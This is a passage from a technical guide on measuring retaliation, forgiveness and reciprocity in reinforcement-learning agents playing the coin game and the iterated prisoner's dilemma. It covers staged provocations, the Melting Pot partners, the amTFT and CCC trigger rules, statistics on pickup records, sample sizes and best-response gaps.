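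The coin game therefore needs a third branch, in which something disturbs the agent but nobody defects. For example, the tester can simply make the agent's coin vanish without the partner touching it. The agent loses its target, as it does in the provoked branch, but it loses no points. If it then takes as many of the partner's coins as it does after a defection, the tester has no evidence of retaliation.

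Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen agents from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 with the training partner to 0.134 with a stranger. Prices between strangers varied so much that the forced change no longer stood out. A scripted partner in the coin game is also a stranger, so the tester should first check that the agent cooperates with the script when the script hasn't provoked it.

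### Measuring the response

Suppose the tester runs *n* sets of branches. In set *i*, the agent takes aᵢ of the partner's coins in the provoked branch and bᵢ in the quiet branch, over a stretch of play whose length the tester fixed in advance. Four measurements describe the response:

- The excess of mismatched pickups is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all *n* sets. It is the number of extra coins that one provocation costs the partner.
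- The delay runs from the provocation to the first point at which the agent's rate of mismatched pickups is clearly higher than in the quiet branch.
- The duration runs from that point until the rate is back near the quiet branch's.
- The time to renewed cooperation ends at the same point as the duration, but starts when the partner begins cooperating again.

It's better to count these in coins of the partner's colour than in steps, since an agent can't retaliate until there is a coin to take. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) counts a price cut as punishment if it comes within five steps of the forced deviation. This is reasonable for sellers that set a price at every step. On a 5×5 coin-game board, reaching the partner's next coin often takes longer, so a five-step window would miss many prompt retaliations.

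Some episodes will end before the agent resumes cooperating. The tester should report how many, because excluding these episodes would make the agent look more forgiving than it is.

In an invented example, a tester saves 100 moments and runs three branches from each. In the provoked branch, the partner takes one coin and then cooperates. For each of the next five coins of the partner's colour, the table gives the number of branches, out of 100, in which the agent took it.

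| Partner's next coins | Partner took the agent's coin | Nothing happened | The agent's coin vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 6 | 14 |
| 2nd | 38 | 7 | 10 |
| 3rd | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 4th | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 5th | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 119 | 30 | 42 |

The excess is (119 − 30) / 100, or 0.89 coins per provocation, so this agent takes back slightly less than one coin for each coin it loses. A vanished coin produced an excess of (42 − 30) / 100, or 0.12, which leaves 0.77 coins that the disturbance doesn't account for. If the tester ignores gaps of five branches or fewer, the response begins with the first coin and lasts for three. Since the partner went back to cooperating at once, the time to renewed cooperation is also three coins.

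The 46 in the top row is an average, so it could mean that the agent retaliates about half the time in any situation, or that it always retaliates in some situations and never in others. The tester can find out which by running the same saved moment many times with different random numbers. The number of provocations needed for a reliable estimate depends on the statistics of pickup records. The quiet column helps distinguish the two kinds of unconditional agent, since both would have an excess of zero. An unconditional cooperator would have zeros in every column, while an unconditional defector would take about half of the partner's coins in every column.

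### Checking that a return to cooperation is forgiveness

An agent may stop retaliating whether or not its partner has resumed cooperating, as amTFT does when its fixed punishment phase ends. To check for this, the tester can split the provoked branch again after the agent has begun to retaliate, with the partner returning to cooperation in one copy and continuing to defect in the other. A forgiving agent resumes cooperating only in the copy where its partner does, or at least does so much sooner there.

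Some agents return to cooperation partly by chance. In *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022) tested a version of tit-for-tat in a four-player coin-collecting game. At each step, the agent has a 0.1 probability of adding 0.3 to a term that makes it more cooperative, whatever its partner has done. They credit this randomness with restoring cooperation that a stricter version had lost. But when the players formed two pairs, their efficiency score rose only from 62.7 to 62.8, far less than the variation between runs. A single observed return to cooperation could easily be due to such randomness, which is another reason to repeat each branch.

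Long retaliation can also mislead, because the agent may be repeating its own last move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the choices of all five language models it compared depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. Such an agent might defect once in response to a provocation and then keep defecting because it has just defected.

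To measure this habit, the tester can override the agent's controls and force it to take one of the partner's coins when the partner has not provoked it. The tester then lets the agent act freely. If it goes on to take more of the partner's coins, habit probably explains part of how long it keeps taking them after a real provocation.

### Melting Pot's reciprocating partners

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides ready-made partners that change their behaviour. Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games for testing how trained agents cope with partners they have never met. Its version of the coin game, Coins, has seven test scenarios. Episodes last at least 300 steps, and "defects" here means collecting coins of any colour.

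| Scenario | What the partner does | What triggers punishment | Punishment | Best reply, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cooperates or always defects | Nothing | None | Defect |
| 1 | Cooperates until provoked | 3 mismatched pickups within 150 steps | Defects for 150 steps | Cooperate |
| 2 | Cooperates until provoked | 1 mismatched pickup | Defects for 100 steps | Cooperate |
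| 3 | Cooperates until provoked | 3 mismatched pickups within 150 steps | Spiteful for 75 steps, then defects for 75 | Cooperate |
| 4 | Cooperates until provoked | 1 mismatched pickup within 100 steps | Spiteful for 50 steps, then defects for 50 | Cooperate |
| 5 | Always cooperates | Nothing | None | Defect |
| 6 | Always defects | Nothing | None | Defect |

In scenario 3, three more mismatched pickups within 150 steps restart the whole punishment. In scenario 4, the partner moves to the next stage only if the tested agent has stopped taking the partner's coins.

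The spiteful partner goes for the other player's coins first, even when this lowers its own reward. Retaliation in the coin game normally increases the retaliator's reward, so an agent that starts taking its partner's coins after a provocation may only have stopped passing up that reward. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of research on pricing programs, similarly distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher something in the short term from punishment that doesn't, and argues that only the costly kind is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. In a coin game with several coins on the board, a tester could look for retaliation that lowers the agent's own reward by counting how often the agent passes a nearer coin of its own to reach one of its partner's.

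Melting Pot's main score is the tested agent's own return, which makes it a poor measure of disposition. In scenario 5, for example, an agent scores highest by exploiting a pure cooperator. Always defecting is the best reply in scenarios 0, 5 and 6, and always cooperating is the recommended reply in the other four. Neither strategy reciprocates, and an average over the seven scenarios would mix success from defecting with success from cooperating.

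The four reciprocating partners never defect first, so they don't test whether the agent retaliates, and they may even penalise an agent that does. For example, if a tit-for-tat agent accidentally takes one of the partner's coins in scenario 2, the partner defects for 100 steps and the agent retaliates. If the agent takes another coin after the partner resumes cooperating, the punishment starts again. An unconditional cooperator that made the same mistake would be punished only once.

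Full cooperation also doesn't seem to be the best reply in scenarios 1 and 3, although the paper says it is. Under the rules, an agent could take two of the partner's coins in every 150 steps without triggering any response. It would gain from this unless going after those coins made it miss its own.

Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard kinds of agent for a billion steps each and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins. This failure is hard to see in the published scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, because the worst agent moved at random and lost so many points that every other agent scored well by comparison. The agents used general-purpose methods from 2022, and the researchers warn that they didn't tune them carefully.

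Melting Pot's partners are probably more useful as agents to provoke than as agents that test others. Their triggers and punishment lengths are known, so a tester can provoke them first to check the procedure. The partner from scenario 2 should respond to a single pickup and stop after 100 steps. The partner from scenario 1 should ignore two pickups and respond to the third. If the measurements don't match these numbers, they won't be reliable for a trained network either.

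### The act, the partner's gain or the agent's own loss

Melting Pot's reciprocators and the imitators of Eccles and colleagues both respond to acts. The reciprocators do this by counting mismatched pickups. Grim also responds to acts, but even a harmless detour triggers its retaliation.

The amTFT agent of Lerer and Peysakhovich responds to what its partner has gained. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the partner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and both players cooperate from then on. Let a\* be the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. The partner's debit for that step is

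D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a\*),

and amTFT adds up these debits in a running total, W.

amTFT estimates D with its own paired-branch test. Whenever the partner takes an action other than a\*, amTFT simulates two batches of games from that moment. One batch starts with the partner's actual action and the other with a\*, and both players cooperate from then on. The debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two batches. If the action gains the partner nothing, the debit is about zero and amTFT ignores it.

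When W passes a threshold T, amTFT defects for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner's loss from the punishment is greater than αW, where α is a constant above 1. (The formula in the paper's theory section reverses the two sides of this loss, but the text is clear.) A higher T makes false alarms rarer but lets a partner defect more before being punished. A higher α deters defection more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful.

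In the coin game, a mismatched pickup gains the partner about 1 point, and mutual defection costs it about 0.5 points per coin that appears, compared with mutual cooperation. With invented settings of 2 for the threshold T and 1.5 for α, the first two pickups bring W to 2, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The third brings it to 3, and the punishment then has to cost the partner more than 4.5 points, so it lasts for a little over nine coins. amTFT's punishment grows with the debt, whereas Melting Pot's partners punish for a fixed time.

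The CCC agent of Peysakhovich and Lerer responds to its own reward, cooperating only while the total it has earned so far is above a threshold. At each step the threshold is

(1 − c) L + c M.

L is a low percentile of what a cooperator has earned by that step in simulated games with another cooperator. M is the average a cooperator has earned by that step against a defector, and c is a small constant. In a fishing game, the researchers used the 10th percentile and set c to 0.05.

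CCC also forgives differently. It returns to cooperation when its own earnings have recovered, and its partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize". In the coin game, the partner could stand aside while CCC takes the partner's coins. CCC may also take enough coins to recover without help, and it then returns to cooperation even though its partner never made amends.

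Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with an experiment on people. One player chooses which of two dice will decide how some money is split. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. An agent like CCC would treat the player as a defector whenever the split came out unfair, even if the player had chosen the die that usually gives an even split. An agent like amTFT would judge the player by the choice of die.

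An agent can also fail to retaliate because it doesn't notice the defection. In the game used by Le Gléau and colleagues, a player helps another by collecting that player's coins, which loses the collector 1 point and gains the owner 2. When the researchers told their tit-for-tat agents how cooperative the other players were, a partner earned 14.5 points more per 100 steps by cooperating than by defecting. When the agents had to estimate this from the others' moves, the partner earned 7.7 points less by cooperating. The retaliation rule was the same in both cases. There were only three runs, but the drop is large. A tester who saw only the second result could have mistaken these agents for near-unconditional cooperators.

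### Telling the three triggers apart

In an ordinary provocation the partner takes a coin, gains a point and costs the agent points, so all three triggers point the same way. To separate them, the tester has to change one at a time. These are the responses to expect from agents that follow each rule exactly:

| Probe | Counts mismatched pickups | Tracks the partner's gain (amTFT) | Tracks its own reward (CCC) |
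|---|---|---|---|
| Partner takes several of the agent's coins | Retaliates | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| Coins become scarce and the partner keeps cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Retaliates |
| Partner takes the agent's coins and the tester supplies extra ones | Retaliates | Retaliates | Cooperates |
| Partner gives up a coin of its own to take one of the agent's | Retaliates | Cooperates | Retaliates if its total falls far enough |

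("Retaliates" is loose in the second row, since CCC would be harming a partner that has done nothing wrong.)

The scarcity probe needs some care with the numbers. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses an 11×11 board on which a coin appears in each cell with probability 0.0005 per step, for 300 steps. This produces about 18 coins per episode, nine of each colour. If CCC played there with the settings from the fishing game, and two cooperators collected every coin, CCC's threshold at the end of the episode would be about 4.5 points.

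At the normal coin rate, chance alone would leave CCC below this threshold in about 5% of games. Halving the rate would raise that share to only about 50%, so a tester could easily miss the effect. Cutting the rate to a quarter of normal would raise it to roughly 90%. Scarcity also leaves fewer coins for CCC to take, so the tester should then restore the normal rate, extend the episode, and count mismatched pickups from that point. The quiet branch has normal coins throughout.

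In the compensation probe, the agent loses 3 points in all for each coin the partner steals, so the tester has to supply three extra coins of the agent's colour per theft and keep the partner away from them.

The test in the last row of the table requires coins that vanish if nobody collects them. The partner stands between two coins that are about to vanish, one of each colour, and takes the agent's. It earns 1 point, the same as it would have earned from its own coin, so its debit is about zero even though the agent has lost 2 points. amTFT's formula therefore gives no grounds for responding to a partner that harms the agent without gaining anything extra. A partner that wasted its own opportunities might even build up credit, since a debit can be negative.

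Trained networks are unlikely to match any column exactly. A network that encountered no shortages in training may behave oddly during one, and a network that doesn't receive its reward as an input can only infer its losses from events on the board. If a network takes more of its partner's coins after a shortage, the tester should also run the probe on an agent known to cooperate unconditionally, to see how much of the rise comes from the changed board.

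## Estimating reciprocity from records of who took which coin

Staging a provocation requires control over the partner. Often a researcher has only recordings of ordinary games, perhaps from self-play or training. These usually contain some defections by the partner, and the researcher can check whether the agent cooperated less after them. This method takes little work and can be used on old data, but it only finds a correlation, which in the coin game can easily arise without retaliation.

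### From pickups to four rates

Write C for an own-colour pickup and D for a mismatched one. The state of the game is then a pair of letters, the agent's last pickup followed by the partner's. In state CD, the agent last took a coin of its own colour and the partner last took one of the agent's. Whenever the agent collects a coin, the researcher notes the state just before and whether the agent cooperated. Here is an invented record of eight pickups:

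| Pickup | Player | Letter | State before the agent's pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | C | None yet |
| 2 | Partner | C | |
| 3 | Agent | C | CC |
| 4 | Partner | D | |
| 5 | Agent | D | CD |
| 6 | Agent | C | DD |
| 7 | Partner | C | |
| 8 | Agent | C | CC |

The share of cooperative pickups in each state gives four rates, p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. In this record, the agent cooperated both times in CC, never in CD and once in DD. The state DC never occurred.

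In the matrix game both players move every round, but here the agent made two pickups (5 and 6) after a single defection by the partner. Pickup 6 raises p_DD and makes the agent look tolerant, though the agent may only have finished retaliating. Keeping only the agent's first pickup after each partner pickup avoids counting one defection twice.

In the matrix game, always defect would score zero in all four states. It doesn't in the coin game, because a defector there also collects coins of its own colour. The selfish agents in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid the partner's. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) puts the own-colour share for indiscriminate collecting at about 1/n with n players, which is one half for two. The expected rates are therefore roughly these:

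| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

(Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.)

The same problem affects the partner's letter. A partner that always defects takes a coin of its own colour about half the time, and is then recorded as having just cooperated. An agent that recognises this partner and defects against it for the whole game will have an own-colour rate of about one half in every state, the same as an unconditional defector. Using the partner's last five or ten pickups instead of only the last one reduces this error.

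### Shaper's start states

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) applied this coding to Shaper, the opponent-shaping agent whose memory carries over between episodes. They used a 3×3 board with wraparound edges and one coin of each colour. They trained Shaper against naive learners, froze its weights and then recorded it playing new naive learners, which kept learning across episodes.

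At the start of an episode neither player has a last pickup. The researchers therefore added five start states, with S for a player that has not yet taken a coin: SS, SC, SD, CS and DS. Shaper's letter comes first. They report these figures:

| State | What has happened | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| SS | Neither player has taken a coin | Shaper cooperates 15% of the time |
| SC | Only the partner has, and it cooperated | Shaper cooperates 25% of the time |
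| CS | Only Shaper has, and it cooperated | 18% of visits in early episodes |
| DS | Only Shaper has, and it defected | 15% of visits in early episodes |
| DC | Shaper last defected, the partner last cooperated | Shaper's cooperation settles at 25% |

CS and DS together made up a third of early visits, so an analysis limited to the four ordinary states would have discarded much of the data.

Khan and colleagues infer from the difference between SS and SC that Shaper first withholds cooperation to test whether its partner is exploitable, then cooperates more once the partner has cooperated. The share of CS is higher than that of DS, which they take as a sign that Shaper is teaching the partner to prefer coins of its own colour. Visits to DC then increase, which they interpret as Shaper exploiting that preference. Shaper still cooperates a quarter of the time in DC, they argue, because a partner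 that never received cooperation would probably learn to always defect.

These inferences depend on the denominators of the percentages. If only 15% of Shaper's first pickups were of its own colour, it should have entered DS more than five times as often as CS, yet CS was more common. The figures might come from different stages of play, but they are more consistent if 15% is the chance of an own-colour pickup on any one step and the chance of a mismatched pickup is about as high. Shaper's first pickups would then split almost evenly between the colours, as they would for an agent that ignored colour, and the low figure for SS would mostly reflect time spent walking.

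Shaper's position or the stage of training could also explain the rise from 15% to 25%. Several steps have usually passed by the time a game reaches SC, and Shaper may have used them to walk towards its own coin. The partner was also learning, so SC may have been more common late in the run, when Shaper's behaviour had changed for other reasons. Comparing SS with SC at the same episode number and distance from the coins would test both explanations.

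### Distance and races

Because a partner that chases the agent's coins leaves its own unguarded, an agent that always goes for the nearest coin can appear to retaliate. In this invented record, the agent ignores its partner completely:

| Which coin is nearer to the agent | Own-colour pickups after the partner cooperated | Own-colour pickups after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
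| Neither | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| The partner's | 5 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
| Total | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Within each row, the agent behaves the same in both columns. The difference in the totals looks like a strong response to defection, but it comes entirely from where the coins were.

The simplest correction is to compare only decisions in which both coins are equally near. In the table, that leaves 25 of 50 against 25 of 50, and the apparent retaliation disappears. The researcher has to measure the distances when the agent's options last changed, such as when a coin appeared or vanished, because at pickup the agent is standing on the coin. This correction discards three quarters of the data here, and it cannot be used on boards with one coin at a time. On those boards, the researcher can instead use only the moments when the coin is the partner's, and compare how often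 the agent takes it from a given distance.

A regression uses all the decisions. With p as the probability that the agent's next pickup is of its own colour, one reasonable model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂y + β₃A + β₄P.

Here x is the number of steps to the partner's coin minus the number to the agent's own, and y is how many steps closer the agent is to the partner's coin than the partner is. A is 1 if the agent's last pickup was a defection and 0 otherwise, and P is defined the same way for the partner. Retaliation makes β₄ negative. For example, a value of −1.1 means an agent that would otherwise take its own coin half the time does so only a quarter of the time after the partner defects.

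The term y matters because a coin can be close and still be out of reach. Khan and colleagues found that trained agents could stop a new partner from learning by collecting every coin before the partner got there. Such a partner hardly appears in the pickup record, whatever it was trying to do. An agent that retaliates by chasing its partner's coin but loses the race also leaves no D in the record. In the version used by Altmann and colleagues, the game carries out the players' moves in random order, so chance decides who gets a coin that both reach on the same step.

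Clumsiness is harder to remove. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* replaced a share of its agents' actions with random ones. The larger the share, the worse the prosocial agents became at avoiding mismatched coins, even though they were just as prosocial as before. These slips happen mostly next to the partner's coins, so the distance terms account for some of them.

### Coins the agent leaves alone

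Pickup records don't show restraint either. An agent that walks past five of its partner's coins and then takes one of its own is recorded as a single C, the same as if it had never come near its partner's coins.

Reciprocity is easier to estimate when the records include opportunities as well as pickups. An opportunity is a moment when the agent could reach one of the partner's coins before the partner. The researcher counts how many opportunities the agent took after the partner cooperated and how many it took after the partner defected. If an agent took 2 of 40 after cooperation and 12 of 40 after defection, its behaviour changed, but its own-colour rate might barely differ between the two cases, especially if it also collected many coins of its own colour.

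Some judgement remains, because a coin that the agent leaves may have been too far away to be worth the walk.

### A partner that responds to the agent

Suppose an agent cooperates for ten pickups, defects for ten and repeats this cycle forever, whatever its partner does. Its partner plays tit-for-tat, and the two take turns collecting coins. For simplicity, every defection here is a mismatched pickup.

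The partner copies each of the agent's pickups, so their last moves always match. The agent repeats its previous move 18 times out of 20. It therefore cooperates 90% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 10% of the time after its partner has defected. These rates make the agent look like a strong reciprocator, although only the partner is responding to the other's moves.

In this case, CC and DD are the only states that occur, so A and P are always equal, and neither regression nor any other calculation can separate their effects. Self-play mixes the two directions of influence in the same way, because both players may respond to each other. A partner scripted to follow a fixed schedule removes the problem, as does a staged provocation.

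### The niceness measure

The last pickup is a crude summary of a partner's behaviour because it doesn't include when the pickup happened. Eccles and colleagues used a measure that fades with time. They trained their imitator alongside a selfish agent, the innovator. In the simpler version, nᵢ is −1 if a player takes the other's coin on step i and 0 otherwise. The player's niceness at step t is

N = Σ 0.95^(t−i) nᵢ,

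with the sum running from the first step to step t. The imitator's penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between its own niceness and the innovator's.

A defection loses half its weight in about 14 steps and more than 90% in 50. If two cooperators split the roughly 50 coins in a 500-step episode equally, each would collect one every 20 steps, and a defection would count for 36% as much as one made a pickup later. The imitator's target therefore depends mostly on the innovator's last pickup or two, and the four-state coding suits it fairly well. But the coding treats a defection from 60 steps ago like one from the previous step. Replacing P in the regression with the partner's niceness would correct this.

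In the second version, a network learns what counts as nice. For an innovator in state s that takes action a, niceness is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the return that the imitator can expect given the innovator's state, and Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the innovator's action is known as well. The difference estimates how much the action helped or hurt the imitator. After training in the coin game, the researchers played 100 episodes with the two agents from one training run and averaged the network's estimates:

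| Innovator's action | Average niceness |
|---|---|
| Takes the imitator's coin | −0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Takes its own coin | −0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Takes no coin | 0.007 ± 0.001 |

The imitator loses 2 points when the innovator takes its coin, so −0.35 seems small. It is probably this small because V had already fallen as the innovator approached, so most of the loss was already expected. The network did give negative values to moves towards the imitator's coins.

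These results show that the network could distinguish harmful pickups from harmless ones. They don't measure retaliation, since an agent could estimate the harm correctly without responding to it. In the coin game, the imitator's pickups stayed close to the innovator's throughout training, which could result from influence in either direction.

Eccles and colleagues measured influence more directly, but in Cleanup, a game in which five players have to clear waste from a river before apples will grow. They trained another network to predict each player's next actions from recorded play, then measured the strength of the connection it had learned from one player to another. With the hand-written niceness measure, the strength was 0.97 from innovator to imitator and 0.30 in the other direction. With learned niceness, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21, compared with 0.27 between purely selfish agents.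 The innovator's influence on the imitator was therefore far above the selfish baseline with the hand-written measure, but only a little above it with learned niceness. A high value shows only that one player's past helps to predict the other's actions, which would be true of copying and avoidance as well as retaliation.

In the coin game, neither kind of imitator produced as much cooperation as amTFT. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) suggest in *The Imitation Game*, a short version of the same work, that their agents' reciprocity was less clear than amTFT's and so harder for a partner to learn from.

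### Strategies that short records cannot separate

Even a perfect record may fit several strategies. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* compared records of ten-round prisoner's dilemma games with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Several of these often prescribe the same ten moves, so the matching procedure returns a set of strategies. The researchers separately counted the records that fitted one strategy, several or none. They describe a match as a resemblance, not as the strategy the model is using.

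A record can distinguish two strategies only if it includes states in which they act differently. Steady mutual cooperation rules out only the always-defect strategy. If the partner defects even once, the agent's next move separates always-cooperate from tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift differ only in DC and DD, the states in which the agent itself has just defected, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in DC. A very cooperative agent may rarely reach these states, even in a long record.

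Human data show how uneven the states can be. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 92 people play 100 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. Pooled over everyone, the counts were:

| State | Decisions | Cooperative | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 4,122 | 3,910 | 95% |
| CD | 980 | 562 | 57% |
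| DC | 980 | 320 | 33% |
| DD | 3,026 | 316 | 10% |

(The paper prints 77.38% for the first rate, but its own counts give 95%.)

CD came up fewer than 11 times per person on average, in 99 rounds. The rates also show why it's a mistake to look only at whether cooperation drops after a partner's defection. Two averages separate the effect of the partner's last move from that of the player's own:

reciprocity = [(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)] / 2

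persistence = [(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)] / 2

For these players, reciprocity is 0.30 and persistence is 0.55. They were more likely to cooperate after being exploited (CD) than after exploiting their partner (DC), which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. This is probably partly habit, but it also comes partly from pooling the players, because steady cooperators make most of the decisions in CD and steady defectors make most of those in DC. Montero-Porras and colleagues therefore grouped the players by the states they had experienced, and then by their responses, before inferring any strategies.

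They also concluded that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly show people learning the game. Two of their players explored for 25 rounds, defected against each other for the next 50 and cooperated for the last 25, so a record that stopped at round 75 would have made both look like committed defectors. An agent with fixed weights is no longer learning the game, but it may need several coin pickups to infer what kind of partner it has.

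### How many provocations are enough

If an agent retaliates with probability p after each provocation, the chance of seeing no retaliation in n independent provocations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. This is a 95% upper bound on the agent's probability of retaliating.

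| Provocations without retaliation | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten unanswered provocations are therefore compatible with an agent that retaliates a quarter of the time.

The bound is often looser in the coin game. An agent that retaliates by switching to collecting coins regardless of colour will still take its own colour about half the time, so if the researcher checks only its next pickup, the bound on the probability of switching is about 6/n.

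Provocations in the same episode are rarely independent. If an agent retaliates only after its third loss, 100 episodes with two provocations each would never show it retaliating. Provocations also accumulate slowly in natural records. If the partner defects in one pickup out of 20, the researcher needs about 2,000 of the agent's pickups to get 100 that follow a defection.

When an agent sometimes takes its partner's coins unprovoked, the researcher has to compare how often it takes them with and without provocation, which requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Shaper's (15% versus 25%) at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 250 independent decisions in each state.

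### Games and training runs

The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training runs. A thousand games played by one trained network describe that network very precisely, but they all share the same starting weights and training history, so they don't show how often the method produces a reciprocator.

With k runs and m games from each, the variance of the average is

σ²_run / k + σ²_game / (km).

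Playing more games shrinks only the second term. If retaliation rates differ between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over three runs has a standard error of at least 0.12, even with a million games. The table of upper bounds also applies to runs. If all three of a method's trained agents retaliate, as many as 63% of its runs could still produce agents that don't.

Published error bars often measure something other than variation between training runs. Those in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* cover 100 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint, and the niceness figures above come from a single run. The 100 "seeds" in Khan and colleagues' coin-game results are 100 new learning partners for agents that had already finished training. Results still varied a great deal across these partners. Shaper's mean return was 4.63 per episode and its median was 3.46, while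 its partners' mean was −3.35 and their median was −1.73, so a minority of partners probably did much worse than the rest.

Gemp and colleagues averaged their coin-game returns over ten training runs and chose their settings on five separate runs, which is better practice. They also saw agents learn to cooperate, defect again for a while and then return to cooperating, which is another reason to test several checkpoints.

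Pooling runs can make agents look reciprocal when they are not. Suppose half of a method's runs produce unconditional cooperators and half produce unconditional defectors, and the researcher records each agent in self-play. The cooperators' partners always cooperate, while the defectors' partners take coins of both colours. In the pooled record, cooperation is much more common after a partner's cooperation than after its defection, although no agent has responded to its partner. Calculating the four rates separately for each run prevents this.

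## Testing whether defection against the agent pays

An agent can retaliate often and still be worth defecting against. Retaliation deters a partner only if it reduces the partner's reward by more than the defection increased it and follows the defections the partner would choose. To test this, the tester freezes the agent's weights, searches for the partner policy that earns the most reward against the agent, and checks whether that policy cooperates.

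In the coin game, fairly little retaliation can be enough to make stealing a net loss for the partner. The partner gains 1 point from each theft and loses 3 points in total for each of its coins that the agent takes. Stealing therefore lowers the partner's score once each theft provokes, on average, more than a third of an extra mismatched pickup. The agent in the invented provocation test makes 0.89 extra pickups per theft, well above this threshold.

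But there may be positions in which the agent never retaliates, which that average would not show, and a partner that steals only there gains a point every time. A tester who stages provocations would find those positions only by luck, while a partner trained to maximise its return is rewarded for finding them.

### The best-response gap

Write V(σ, π) for the average return of a partner with policy σ against the frozen agent π, and C for the policy of always cooperating. The best-response gap is

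G(π) = max V(σ, π) − V(C, π),

where the maximum is over all the policies the partner could use. A gap of zero means that no partner can do better than by always cooperating. A positive gap means that some pattern of defection pays, and its size is what the partner gains by it. The true gap can't be negative, because always cooperating is one of the policies in the maximum. A clearly negative estimate therefore shows that the search failed.

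The gap is easy to calculate for simple strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs in the table are 2 points higher than those given earlier, so that mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. All figures are long-run averages per round.

| Agent | Partner's best return | Return of an always-cooperating partner | Gap | Agent's return against the best response | Agent's return in self-play |
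|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both unconditional agents have a gap of 1, because neither gives its partner any reason to cooperate. A positive gap alone therefore doesn't show that an agent cooperates too readily. Tit-for-two-tats would do well against an always-defect script, since it loses two rounds and then defects for the rest of the game. But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never makes it retaliate.

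Scripted partners can give a lower bound on the gap. For example, the unconditional cooperator had an IncentC of −41 in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, so its gap is at least 41 points a game.

Even a perfect reciprocator has a small positive gap if its partner knows when the game ends. Against tit-for-tat in a six-round game, the partner gains 1 point by defecting in the last round. In a 50-step coin game, one unpunished theft near the end is worth 0.02 points per step, compared with a cooperative return of about 0.34. Ending episodes at random times removes most of this incentive.

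### Tree search

A tree search plans each move by simulating what the agent would do next. In their study of Best Response Shaping (BRS), Aghajohari and colleagues used a complete search for a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The program branches on both of its own options in every round, which gives only 64 sequences of its own moves. It samples the agent's moves from the agent's policy and picks the path that earns it the most.

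With four moves available at each of 50 steps, the coin game has about 10³⁰ possible move sequences, far too many to list. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples some of the possible continuations, plays the move that has the best average result in the samples, and repeats the process from the next position.

The search requires a simulator that can restart from any position and a copy of the agent that can restart with it, including its memory. It needs no training, but choosing each move takes a lot of computation. If the search simulates 100 games to the end of the episode for each of its four possible moves, a single 50-step game takes about half a million simulated steps. The search also can't play against itself, because each copy would have to simulate the other simulating it.

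Scoring the search on the same simulations it used to plan can give a misleading result. If the agent acts with some randomness, the path with the highest return may be one on which the agent happened to cooperate a lot, and that return will overstate what a partner can earn. The tester should therefore count only returns from new games in which the agent's moves are sampled again.

### Training a new opponent

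The other method is to train a new agent against the frozen one by ordinary reinforcement learning. A naive learner, which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, is enough in principle because the frozen agent doesn't learn. The tester has to play many games against the agent but doesn't need to see its weights or restart it from chosen positions. Training takes a long time, but the trained opponent takes little compute to run.

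A new network may fail simply because it plays badly. Aghajohari and colleagues point out in the LOQA paper that an agent in the coin game has to learn to take coins before it can learn whether to cooperate. Starting from a network that already collects coins well partly avoids this problem. The opponent should also have a memory, or it may not be able to tell whether the agent is still retaliating.

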